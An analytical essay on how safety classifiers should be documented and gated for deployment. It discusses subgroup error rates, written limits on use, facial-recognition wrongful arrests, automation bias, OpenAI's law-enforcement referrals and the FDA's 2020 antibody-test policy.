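Even with perfect labels, some differences between groups are unavoidable. The best-known dispute about this concerned COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of Black defendants who didn't reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants who didn't reoffend. Its developer replied that a high score was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), by the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, explained why both statements were true.

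The explanation needs only the formula for precision, solved for the false positive rate. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate π, it becomes

f = r × [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision]

If two groups have the same recall and the same precision, their false positive rates are proportional to π ÷ (1 − π), where π is each group's base rate. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. The two rates are equal only if the base rates are equal or the classifier never raises a false alarm (leaving aside a classifier that catches nothing).

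Take two groups that each send 100,000 messages, with a base rate of 2% in group A and 1% in group B. The classifier has 90% recall and 50% precision in both:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 1,800 | 900 |
| False alarms | 1,800 | 900 |
| Harmless messages | 98,000 | 99,000 |
| False positive rate | 1.8% | 0.9% |

A harmless message from group A is twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B. The developer could instead hold the false positive rate at 1% in both groups, with recall still at 90%. Precision would then be about 65% in group A and 48% in group B, so flags on group B's messages would be wrong more often.

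Which rate should be equal across subgroups depends on what happens after a flag. If a company suspends accounts automatically, an innocent user cares about the chance of being suspended, which is closer to the false positive rate. A reviewer who has to decide how far to trust a flag needs precision to be similar across subgroups, or at least needs to know that it differs. For a classifier that finds abused children, recall matters most.

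This result does not excuse the gap in OpenAI's card, though developers sometimes cite it as if it excused any gap. A change in a group's base rate affects neither recall nor the false positive rate, as long as the images themselves and the threshold stay the same. The 61.3% recall for positive images tagged as Black must therefore come from how the classifier scores those images, unless the tags, the labels or chance produced it. A developer could raise that recall to the level of the other groups without breaking any mathematical rule. Doing so might make precision unequal, which most people would accept in order to find more abused children.

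### Groups that nobody recorded, and groups that overlap

Measuring subgroup errors requires knowing who belongs to which group. The race labels in OpenAI's card are estimates, which can be wrong. Suppose 20% of the images tagged as Black show children of other groups, for whom recall is 88%, and the tagging errors are unrelated to how hard an image is to detect. Recall for the correctly tagged images would then be (61.3 − 0.2 × 88) ÷ 0.8, or about 55%, and the real gap would be wider than the published one. But if the tagging tool tends to label dark or blurred photographs as Black, part of the published gap reflects image quality. People could distinguish these cases by checking a sample of the tags.

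The categories may also be wrong for the purpose. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, which is what an image classifier responds to. Skin tone would probably be a better choice, with race kept as a second breakdown so the results can be compared with other American data. Rodriguez and colleagues also expect classifiers trained on other collections, such as Britain's Child Abuse Image Database, to perform differently.

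Text services usually know even less about their users. A chatbot company rarely asks for race or first language, and many users would refuse to answer. The company can still recruit volunteers who state their background and agree to have their messages scored. It can also have fluent speakers rewrite test messages in a dialect, so that only the dialect changes. Both methods can reveal a large gap between groups, but neither gives the error rate on real traffic. Translated tests of language coverage have the same limitation. For CSAM, the secure test servers that François and colleagues propose would return results by group, so each developer wouldn't have to assemble the data alone.

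If nobody has measured a group, the declaration should say "not measured". A blank is easy to mistake for the absence of a problem.

The shortage of data is worse where groups overlap. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph, using 1,270 faces. The highest error rate among the three systems was 34.7% for darker-skinned women and 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Separate results for women and for darker-skinned people would have understated the error rate for darker-skinned women.

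Reporting error rates separately by dialect and by age can completely hide differences between groups defined by both. Suppose a classifier's false positive rate is 2% for younger speakers of dialect A and older speakers of dialect B, and 10% for older speakers of A and younger speakers of B. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 6% for each dialect and each age group.

No developer can reliably report errors for every combination of subgroups. Five racial groups, four age bands and two sexes make 40 combinations, so a test set of 1,240 positive images would average only 31 per combination. In OpenAI's results, recall was low for images tagged as Black, and performance was weaker for the youngest children. A classifier might do even worse on images in both groups, so a developer could start by collecting extra cases there.

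### Equalise, set a floor or disclose

People who want equal error rates argue that a child's chance of being found shouldn't depend on skin colour, and that an innocent user's chance of suspension shouldn't depend on dialect. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made part of this precise by requiring equal recall in every group. They also showed how to meet this requirement with an existing classifier by giving each group its own threshold.

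For CSAM, this would mean a lower threshold for images of people tagged as Black. A platform would have to estimate the race of the people in every uploaded image, which would be intrusive, and it would apply the wrong threshold whenever the estimate was wrong. Improving the training data would avoid this, because the developer would need to know people's groups only during training and testing, but it is slower and may not work.

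A worse problem with strict equality is that a developer can satisfy it by making the classifier worse for the other groups. Suppose 100 of 1,000 positive images are tagged as showing Black children, and the classifier finds 61% of those and 88% of the rest, or 853 images. If the developer raises the other groups' threshold until their recall is also about 61%, the classifier finds only about 610. It misses about 240 more images and finds no additional Black children. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, and argue that much fairness research permits it by default.

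A minimum standard for the worst-served group avoids levelling down, because making other groups worse doesn't help the developer to meet it. The rule might require every group to have recall of at least 80% or, for suspensions, a false positive rate of at most 0.5%. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) trained models to do as well as possible on whichever group they served worst. Accuracy for that group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. None of those tasks involved abuse images, and the method needs group labels for the training data.

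Somebody has to choose the floor, and any choice is partly arbitrary. The floor also needs a rule for uncertainty. If the lower end of the 95% interval must be above 80%, a classifier needs to catch 30 of 31 images, or 262 of 310. A good classifier could easily fail the smaller test by bad luck, so the developer has a reason to collect more cases from small groups. A rule based only on the measured percentage would let a classifier pass because of a lucky result on 31 images.

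If a classifier only has to meet a minimum recall for each group, two groups could have recall of 81% and 95%. An advocate of equal recall would object that the first group is still worse off.

The objection is fair, and a declaration can partly address it by requiring an investigation whenever the gap between groups exceeds a stated size, even if every group is above the floor.

People who would require only disclosure fear that penalizing OpenAI for its embarrassing figure would discourage other companies from measuring subgroup errors. François and colleagues also argue that a team that knows where its classifier is weak can add other safeguards or send more of the affected material to human reviewers.

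Disclosing subgroup errors has helped reduce them before. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three companies named in *Gender Shades*. All had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Rodriguez and colleagues cite this line of research as a reason to expect openness to reduce bias in child safety too.

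The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because outsiders had measured the face systems and could do so again, while hardly anyone outside a few authorised organisations can lawfully hold the images needed to test a CSAM classifier. The people harmed by its errors also can't choose another product. A platform that reads the card still doesn't know which images the classifier missed, so it can't send them to reviewers. It could lower its threshold for all images, which would cause more false alarms, or rely more on user reports and on matching uploads against known material.

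Disclosure alone therefore seems too weak for a classifier that protects or punishes people, and strict equality is the wrong requirement. A minimum performance level for each subgroup, with published counts and a date for the next test, fits what Rodriguez and colleagues ask of OpenAI better than either. This minimum would have to apply to every vendor, and unmeasured groups would have to count as not yet meeting it. Otherwise, companies would benefit from publishing nothing. It is harder to decide whether a classifier that misses the minimum should stay out of use, because the tool it replaces may have a worse gap that nobody has measured.

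## Whether written limits on use restrain what people do

A classifier can have low error rates for every group and still do harm if somebody uses its score for a decision it wasn't tested for. A declaration is meant to prevent this by stating a context of use, the use that someone validated, and a non-use boundary, which rules out other uses. Stating these limits may not change what people do.

### What a context of use has to specify

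The term "context of use" comes from the regulation of drugs and medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) defines it as the "specific role and scope" of an AI model in answering a stated question. The role is what the model's output is for, and the scope is whether anything else helps settle the answer. The agency took the idea from an engineering standard for computer models of medical devices. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in March 2026, and its recommendations aren't binding.

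Two hypothetical examples in the FDA's guidance show why scope matters. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of spending 24 hours under observation. In the second, a model checks photographs of vials for the right volume of a drug, and staff also measure a sample from every batch. A wrong decision would be serious in both cases, but the FDA rates the first use as high risk and the second as medium because the staff's measurements reduce the model's influence. It expects stricter performance criteria where the risk is higher.

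For a safety classifier, the context of use should state the decision, who makes it, what else that person sees, the threshold, and how someone can appeal. A company that looks for users planning violence might write:

> Reviewers use version 3 of the score, with a threshold of 0.9, to choose which conversations to read. They see the whole conversation and the account's history, and they record a verdict before they see the score. Two reviewers must agree before we suspend an account. We tell the user why, and a third reviewer, who sees neither earlier verdict, decides any appeal.

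Each item changes what the error rates mean. Without the threshold, nobody can tell which false positive rate applies. If reviewers see only the flagged message, the score influences them far more than if they read the whole conversation. Appeals correct some mistakes and provide evidence of how common mistakes are, though that evidence is easy to misread. If 200 of 1,000 suspended users appeal and 50 of them win, at least 5% of the suspensions were wrong. The true share could be much higher, because wrongly suspended users don't always appeal.

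Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, would add the workload, the incentives and how people are likely to depart from the planned use to the documentation. In their example, a rail company uses AI to rank job applicants, and the ranking could influence staff just by determining which applications they see first. A review queue sorted by a classifier's scores would have the same effect, even if reviewers couldn't see the scores.

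### A boundary and a disclaimer

Many products come with a general warning. For the violence classifier, it might read:

> This classifier can make mistakes. Customers should use it responsibly and should not rely on it as the sole basis for important decisions.

A customer could suspend thousands of people without clearly breaking this rule. "Important" is undefined, and any scrap of extra evidence means that the score is no longer the "sole basis". A non-use boundary for the same classifier would be more specific:

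> Nobody may use this score to suspend an account, to report anyone to the police or to rank users by how dangerous they are. We tested it only for choosing conversations to review. In that test, 92 of every 100 flagged conversations were harmless, and we have no evidence that the score separates people who intend violence from people who write about it. A reviewer who has read the whole conversation may suspend an account because of what the conversation contains, but may not count the score as evidence. Anyone who wants to lift one of these limits must first measure precision for that decision on their own traffic.

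An auditor could check whether a customer had followed this version. This version also gives the reason for each limit, so a customer can see that the ban on police reports is more than a legal precaution. Its last sentence applies the 2014 testing *Standards*' rule that whoever adopts an unvalidated use must justify it.

OpenAI has published at least one limit of this kind, in its developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. The guide warns that OpenAI's general moderation service "isn't a substitute for dedicated CSAM detection" and explains that the category for sexual content involving minors works only on text. This warning identifies a specific use and gives developers a reason to avoid it. But like the service's documentation, the guide also suggests intervening on accounts, and it doesn't say how much evidence that requires.

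Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, propose a document that ties the evidence for a claim to the uses it permits. In their example, an employer uses a model to predict how long people stay in a job, takes a low prediction as a sign that an applicant lacks diligence, and rejects the applicant. Even if the prediction is accurate, the inference about diligence could be unfounded, since people also leave jobs because of bad conditions or better offers. The document would also set out what happens if the justification fails, including whether the institution must reconsider past decisions. This is a useful addition for safety classifiers because, if a company discovers that its score was unfit for suspensions, correcting the declaration doesn't help the people it has already suspended.

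### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, providers must state in the instructions for use the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy. They must also describe the measures for human oversight and the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights that could arise from intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Commission's *Article 15* page adds that the instructions must declare the accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them.

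These duties cover much of a declaration but leave gaps. Providers must report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", and Article 13 doesn't require a list of forbidden uses. A provider could therefore describe the risks of a misuse without prohibiting it.

The duties aren't in force yet either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets their start at 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Systems on sale before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The high-risk list covers areas such as hiring, education, policing and biometric identification, so it probably doesn't include a chatbot company's moderation classifier. As of December 2026, the Act therefore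 does not require OpenAI or Anthropic to publish instructions of this kind for the classifiers that check their users' messages.

### Emotion recognition at work and in schools

The EU has banned some uses of AI outright rather than rely on instructions. Since 2 February 2025, it has prohibited the sale and use of AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The legal text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* page, makes an exception for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. According to the firm's *Recital 18* page, emotions include anger, shame and amusement, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue, so an employer may still use a system that detects tired drivers.

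*Recital 44*, on the European Commission's site, gives the reasons. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and one person may vary from day to day. The recital lists "limited reliability", a lack of specificity and "limited generalisability" as the main faults of these systems. In a declaration's terms, the scores are inconsistent, respond to things other than the emotion, and have error rates that don't carry over to new people and settings. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education.

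Supporters of documentation could reply that the ban is unnecessary. If the science is that weak, an honest declaration would show it, and no sensible employer would buy the product. A ban also applies to better systems that someone might build later.

But the employer is the one who reads the declaration, and an employer who wants an excuse to discipline someone may not care about the error rate. The employee bears the mistakes and often can't refuse to be scored. More accurate scores wouldn't fully solve this, because a manager who could reliably read every employee's anger would have even more power over them. The best case for prohibiting some uses, however well a developer documents them, depends on this power at least as much as on accuracy.

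The law treats the two reasons unequally. If unreliability were enough for a ban, the ban should cover the police too, but emotion recognition outside work and education is generally classed as high-risk and remains legal. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reports criticism of this gap from a writer who feared that police and border officers would use the technology. A suspect has no more power over a police officer than an employee has over a manager, so it is hard to see a principle behind the difference. EPIC, an American privacy group, regards the technology as flawed in every setting.

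The ban doesn't cover a classifier that infers malicious intent from typed messages, because ordinary text isn't biometric data. But its scores could have the same three faults, and a user whom a company reports to the police has very little power over what happens next.

### Police and facial recognition matches

Facial recognition provides the best-documented test of a written limit on use. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database and returns possible matches. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud after a match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. According to his complaint, the police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had a policy that matches were only investigative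 leads and could not establish identity on their own. The complaint accuses the detective of ignoring this limit, though it was clear and specific.

In November 2026 a federal judge let the case proceed and denied the detective immunity at this stage. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling may restrain other detectives more than the policy did, because they could now have to defend themselves in court.

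Robert Dillon's case shows how a similarity score can mislead. Police arrested him in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, more than 300 miles from his home. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that facial recognition software gave him a similarity score of 93%. The *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on his behalf by the American Civil Liberties Union, alleges that the investigating officer treated the result as a near-certain identification and left evidence in his favour out of the warrant application.

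A similarity of 93% measures how alike two pictures are, not the probability that they show the same person. Suppose a database holds 10 million faces and one innocent person in a million would score at least 93% against a given picture. A search would then return about ten innocent people. Even if the culprit were also in the database and scored at least 93%, each match would have about a one in 11 chance of being right.

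A restaurant employee also picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. Unlike the check in the FDA's vial example, this second piece of evidence wasn't independent of the first, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the person in the footage. ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* describes the same sequence in several cases. Police put the match among photographs of people who look less like the suspect, and the witness naturally picks the match. At least seven wrongful arrests followed line-ups of this kind.

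Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time, an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike 60% of the time. In a normal line-up, being picked multiplies the odds of guilt by eight (80 ÷ 10). After a facial recognition search, where an innocent suspect would be a lookalike, it multiplies them by only 1.3 (80 ÷ 60), so odds of 1 to 10 become about 1 to 7.5. An officer who treats the pick as confirmation will badly overestimate the strength of the case. A rule against using a match as the "sole basis" for an arrest would not prevent this, because the officer also has a witness.

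Mistakes can also outlast a correction. In *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, Payne (2026) reports on another man arrested in a Jacksonville case, who lost $45,000 and was separated from his daughter by court order. A judge later ordered the case expunged, but one police report that should have disappeared remained. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) blames the arrests there on officers who treated possible matches as grounds for arrest instead of as leads to investigate.

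These cases show that a written limit can fail, but not how often. Several of the details come from complaints that the police may contest. Wrongful arrests also attract more attention than matches that officers checked and properly discarded, and nobody has counted the discarded matches.

### Experiments on deference

Experiments help here because the researchers know which advice is wrong. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked more than 300 volunteers to judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers first saw a decision of "same" or "different" that supposedly came from a computer or another person. Their judgements shifted towards that decision, whichever source they believed it came from. They were still about as good at telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, but the decision changed how much resemblance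 they needed before calling a pair a match.

Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that appeared to come from an AI system. The least experienced group was right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

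People don't always defer to algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. A reviewer who sees hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss correct ones. An instruction to "use your own judgement" is unlikely to stop reviewers from deferring too much or dismissing correct alarms.

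Deference to scores matters most when harm is rare. In the earlier example of 10 million conversations, reviewers who wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless flags confirmed more harmless users than dangerous ones. If seeing a high score raises that error rate to 5%, they confirm 500 harmless users and at most 90 dangerous ones, and the share of correct confirmations falls from about 47% to 15%.

A company can measure how much scores influence its reviewers by showing some of them the true score and others a false one. It can reduce that influence by hiding scores until reviewers have recorded a verdict. Hiding scores won't be enough if the queue contains only conversations with high scores, so the company should mix in some that the classifier didn't flag.

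### Testing a use that nobody intended

When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download and run the model, and the developer cannot see how they use it. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content under a policy the operator writes. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) recommends them for classification and names chatting with users as an unintended use. OpenAI still tested them as chatbots, because somebody could use them that way.

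The test results give developers some reason to heed the warning before putting the safeguard model in a chat product. In the harder set of test conversations about self-harm intent, 13.6% of the larger model's replies contained unsafe content, compared with 5.0% for the general model it came from. OpenAI describes such declines as "minor degradations", but the rate of unsafe replies nearly tripled. In some other categories, the safeguard model did slightly better than the general model.

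Testing foreseeable misuse is a better response than adding another disclaimer. But OpenAI gave much less attention to the intended use, classification. Only two of the report's ten tables cover it, and the other eight cover chat or general abilities. OpenAI tested 14 languages with exam questions, which it acknowledges don't directly test classification under a policy.

In the main classification result, the larger model scored 46.3% on a test that counted an answer as correct only if the model got every policy right. If there were five policies and its mistakes were independent, that would mean about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so readers can't make this estimate for the actual test. The report also gives no false positive rate for any policy.

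### Two hundred police referrals

OpenAI controls ChatGPT, so it can decide what happens after a flag. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, covers the company's announcement of 30 October. Trained staff review automated flags in context before making a referral. The criteria are flexible enough that a user need not have named a target, a method and a time.

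OpenAI said that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, but it did not disclose how many conversations were behind them, which agencies received them, how many led to arrests or how many proved unfounded. OpenAI wrongly reported about 20 people in three months if nine in ten referrals were justified, and about 100 if only half were, which could easily happen with a threat this rare.

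One of the cases OpenAI linked to shows why it matters what the next decision-maker sees. OpenAI passed information about a Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If it did, OpenAI's reviewers may have judged the whole conversation while the investigators saw only his side of it.

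Two hundred cases are few enough to follow up individually. Arrests alone wouldn't provide a good error rate, because a successful intervention may prevent the crime that would have confirmed the threat was real. OpenAI could ask outside experts to read the referred conversations, mixed with similar ones it didn't refer, without telling them which were which. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but hasn't committed to publishing an error rate for referrals.

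### Restrictions that don't depend on goodwill

A provider can back a written limit with conditions that are harder to ignore. OpenAI gives its new CSAM classifier only to organisations that apply and receive approval. According to ROOST, applicants must show that they can check the images the classifier flags and send reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Google's Content Safety API, which is also meant to find unseen abuse images, returns a priority for human review, so its output indicates the decision it is meant to support. By contrast, the gpt-oss-safeguard models come with only a licence and a usage policy.

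| Condition | What it can prevent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written boundary | Honest mistakes by people who read it | People don't read it, or ignore it |
| Contract or licence | Misuse by customers who fear a lawsuit or losing access | The provider rarely sees what a customer does with a score |
| Vetted access | Use by organisations that can't review flags | Approval shows that they can review, not that they always do |
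| Required human review | Fully automatic penalties | Reviewers defer to the score |
| No raw score | Mistaking a score for a probability of guilt | A customer can automatically penalise everything marked high priority |

Vetted access seems the strongest limit because the provider can refuse or withdraw it, but it does not ensure that people review the flags. Coop, the free review tool that ROOST connects to OpenAI's classifier, supports appeals and review queues, but also automatic enforcement rules. An organisation could have everything it needs for human review and still let a rule close accounts. To know whether this happened, the provider would need records of what followed each flag. It could require customers to keep them, and audit a sample.

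Stricter conditions also have drawbacks. ROOST notes that thousands of registered online services report little or no abuse material, and warns that tighter rules without better tools could leave only the largest companies able to comply. Withholding raw scores makes misuse harder, but it also stops a careful operator from choosing its own threshold or checking calibration. A provider could avoid much of this problem by giving ordinary customers a review priority, and giving raw scores only to auditors and to operators who agree to publish their error rates.

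## Whether one failed part should block deployment

Vetted access lets a provider turn customers away, but somebody still has to decide when a classifier is ready for anyone to use. The strictest deployment gate keeps a classifier out of the declared use if it fails any part of the declaration, even if it does well on the rest.

### Six claims that must all hold

The argument for this rule treats a declaration as a chain, in which every claim must hold. A company that suspends people because of a score relies on six claims: the score measures intent to harm, nothing else explains the score, the tested population resembles the current users, the error rates are low enough, they are low enough for every group, and staff use the score as described. (The seventh part, the non-use boundary, is a rule, so it can't be true or false.) Kane's inferences from a score to a decision form the same kind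 of chain. A tiny error rate at detecting harmful requests in English doesn't show that the classifier can identify people who mean harm, or how well it will work in Amharic.

Suppose each of the six claims is 90% likely to be true. If they are independent, the chance that all six are true is

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

A company that is fairly confident about each part would then have only a slightly better than even chance of having a sound basis for its suspensions.

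The 53% assumes that the claims are independent, meaning that learning whether one is true wouldn't change the odds on the others. That is unlikely, because careless labelling, for example, can undermine the claims about the construct, the error rates and the group results at once. If failures tend to occur together, the chance that every claim holds is higher than 53%, and it reaches 90% if they always coincide. If no two claims could fail together, it would be only 40%. Nobody can measure the 90% assumed for each claim, so the 53% is an illustration and shouldn't appear in a declaration.

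The whole justification can't be more likely to hold than its least likely part, whether or not the parts are independent. If there is only a 20% chance that the score measures intent, there is at most a 20% chance that the suspensions are justified, however good the other five parts are. That is the best argument for the strict rule, but it doesn't establish how high the chance needs to be, which depends on the decision. A 53% chance may be plenty for sending a conversation to a reviewer and far too low for sending it to the police.

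### Why a total score hides a gap

If deployment depended on the average mark across all parts, a classifier could pass despite a serious gap in one of them. Suppose a company marks each of the seven parts out of 100, weights them equally and sets the pass mark at 80. Classifier A gets 95 on six parts and zero for its population, because nobody tested it in the language its users speak. It passes with an average of 81, while Classifier B, which has no serious gap, fails with 78 on every part.

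Doubling the weight of the population mark would lower A's overall score to 71. But a classifier with a zero for its construct and 95 for everything else would then score 83. Any set of weights has this problem if enough good marks can outweigh a zero.

Adding up test results makes more sense within a part than across parts. Three imperfect tests for shortcuts can together give decent evidence that a classifier doesn't depend on message length, because each covers some of what the others miss. But they can't make up for a missing test in Amharic, because they don't measure how well the classifier works in that language.

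All-or-nothing rules can also block a good classifier by chance. Suppose a classifier is good enough on all seven parts, but each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing it. If the tests are independent, the classifier has a 30% chance of failing at least one. If the gate also tests 40 subgroups separately, each with the same 5% chance of a false failure, the chance of at least one false failure among them is 87%. A strict gate therefore needs larger samples or a rule, set before the company sees any results, for retesting narrow failures.

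The decision to block deployment also depends on whether the intended use requires the failed part. In all four model families, the Fujitsu probes failed a check on whether their signal caused the model's behaviour. That failure would matter to a researcher who claimed to have found the cause of unsafe replies, but not to an operator who only wants to select replies for review.

### What withholding the image classifier would have done

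Critics of a strict gate point out that evidence comes in degrees, so a large margin on one part can sometimes make up for doubt about another. If a company can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% and measured a rate below 0.1% in testing, the rate among new users could be ten times as high as in the test without changing the decision. The claim that "no part can make up for another" is therefore slightly too strong, though no margin would help if the score measured the wrong thing.

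Opponents of blocking also point out that it harms people the classifier would have protected. OpenAI's CSAM classifier found 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, so it would have failed a rule requiring 80% recall for every group, and blocking it would have removed its detections for all groups.

Suppose a platform has no way to detect new abuse images and receives 100 of them a month, ten of which are tagged as showing Black children. If OpenAI had held the classifier back for six months to fix the gap, the platform would have missed about 510 images that the classifier could have found, assuming 88% recall for the other groups. About 37 of those would have been images of Black children, the group the rule was meant to protect. Such platforms exist, since ROOST describes classifiers for new material as often prohibitively expensive and difficult to obtain. Matching uploads against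 known images is cheaper, but it can't find an image that nobody has reported before.

OpenAI's reviewers would also have kept checking nearly twice as many flagged images to find about the same amount of abuse. Platforms with other vendors' classifiers would have kept using them, with gaps that nobody outside can see. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies keep quiet partly because they fear criticism or even legal liability, and blocking only the vendor that had measured a gap would add to that fear.

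The case for withholding the classifier is stronger when a platform already has a tool. Suppose the existing tool finds 75% of abuse images in every group. Switching to OpenAI's classifier would raise overall recall to about 85%, which the platform would probably count as progress, but recall for images tagged as Black would fall to 61%. Release also weakens the pressure to fix the gap, because a developer loses something every month a product is delayed but may lose nothing from a known weakness in a free product.

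Both problems have remedies short of a ban. A platform can run the new classifier alongside its old one and send reviewers whatever either flags, which can't lower recall for any group, though it takes more reviewers' time. It shouldn't drop the old tool until somebody has compared the two on the same images, group by group. OpenAI could also commit to a date when the approval lapses unless recall has improved. With these conditions, releasing the classifier seems clearly better than withholding it. The gap would still rule out some uses, such as treating a low score as evidence that an image is safe.

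### Antibody tests in 2020

On 16 March 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed companies to sell COVID-19 antibody tests, which look in blood for signs of a past infection, without prior review. A developer had to validate its own test, notify the agency, and state on every report that the FDA hadn't reviewed the test and that the test couldn't diagnose or rule out an infection (Oakes, 2021, *CDRH officials dissect early-pandemic test guidance missteps*). Within seven weeks, the FDA made its rules much stricter.

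The FDA had reasons to hurry, because tests for the virus itself had arrived late and one from the CDC had proved unreliable. Mintz's *Rough Seas for COVID-19 Serology Tests Lead to Course Correction by FDA* (2020) describes a widespread view that the March policy overcorrected for those failures.

The number of COVID-19 antibody tests on the market rose from 37 at the end of March to about 164 a month later, according to MD+DI, a medical-device publication. Many were poor. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) describes how Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests in the mistaken belief that they could diagnose current infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, or a false positive rate of 3%. The real specificity was close to 20%, so about 80% of people without antibodies would have tested positive. Laredo's tests failed on both their error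 rate and their context of use.

The FDA reversed its policy on 4 May, a date that CDC's *FDA Updates Policy about Serology Tests for COVID-19* (2020) confirms. Commercial manufacturers now had ten business days to apply for emergency authorisation and hand over their validation data. The agency also set performance thresholds, which it called recommendations:

| Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Overall sensitivity (recall) | At least 90%, on 30 or more positive samples |
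| Specificity | At least 95%, on 75 or more negative samples |
| Sensitivity for IgM, an early type of antibody | At least 70% |
| Sensitivity for IgG, a later type | At least 90% |

These samples are small. A test that detected 27 of 30 positive samples would just reach 90% sensitivity, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. In 2021 the FDA accepted a combined sensitivity of 87% from developers with large enough samples. A gate can therefore have a pass mark and still account for how strong the evidence is.

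Meeting the thresholds didn't make a test suitable for every purpose. If 5% of people have been infected, a test with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity gives 45 true positives and about 48 false positives per 1,000 people tested. In *Insight into FDA's Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, the agency's account of the change, Shah and Shuren warned that even a high-performing test could give as many false results as true ones where infection was rare, and that some people might need two tests.

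By February 2021 the new policy had led the FDA to remove 225 tests from its website, send 15 warning letters and issue import alerts on 88 companies, according to MedTech Dive. A few months later, West and colleagues reported that 240 tests had been barred from distribution. The FDA didn't recall the barred tests that companies had already sold.

Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, defended the March policy when he helped to announce its replacement. In February 2021, he and Timothy Stenzel, another senior official, called the March policy flawed in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They conceded that other factors may have contributed but wrote, "our March 16 policy allowed it to happen." They said that, given what they had since learned, they would not have let companies sell antibody tests without review and authorisation, even within the original limits.

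According to a summary from Harvard, Weinstein, Freedberg and colleagues argued in a 2020 article that waiting for guaranteed accuracy was unlikely to work in a pandemic, and that decision-makers should compare an imperfect test with the consequences of doing nothing. Their argument supports a gate that a test passes if it is better than no test, but it doesn't support selling tests whose accuracy nobody has checked, because then nobody can make the comparison.

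This episode is the closest thing to a natural experiment on deployment gates, but it is an imperfect one because demand for antibody tests would have been high under any policy. The White House was promoting the tests as a way to reopen the economy, and the government required insurers to pay for them.

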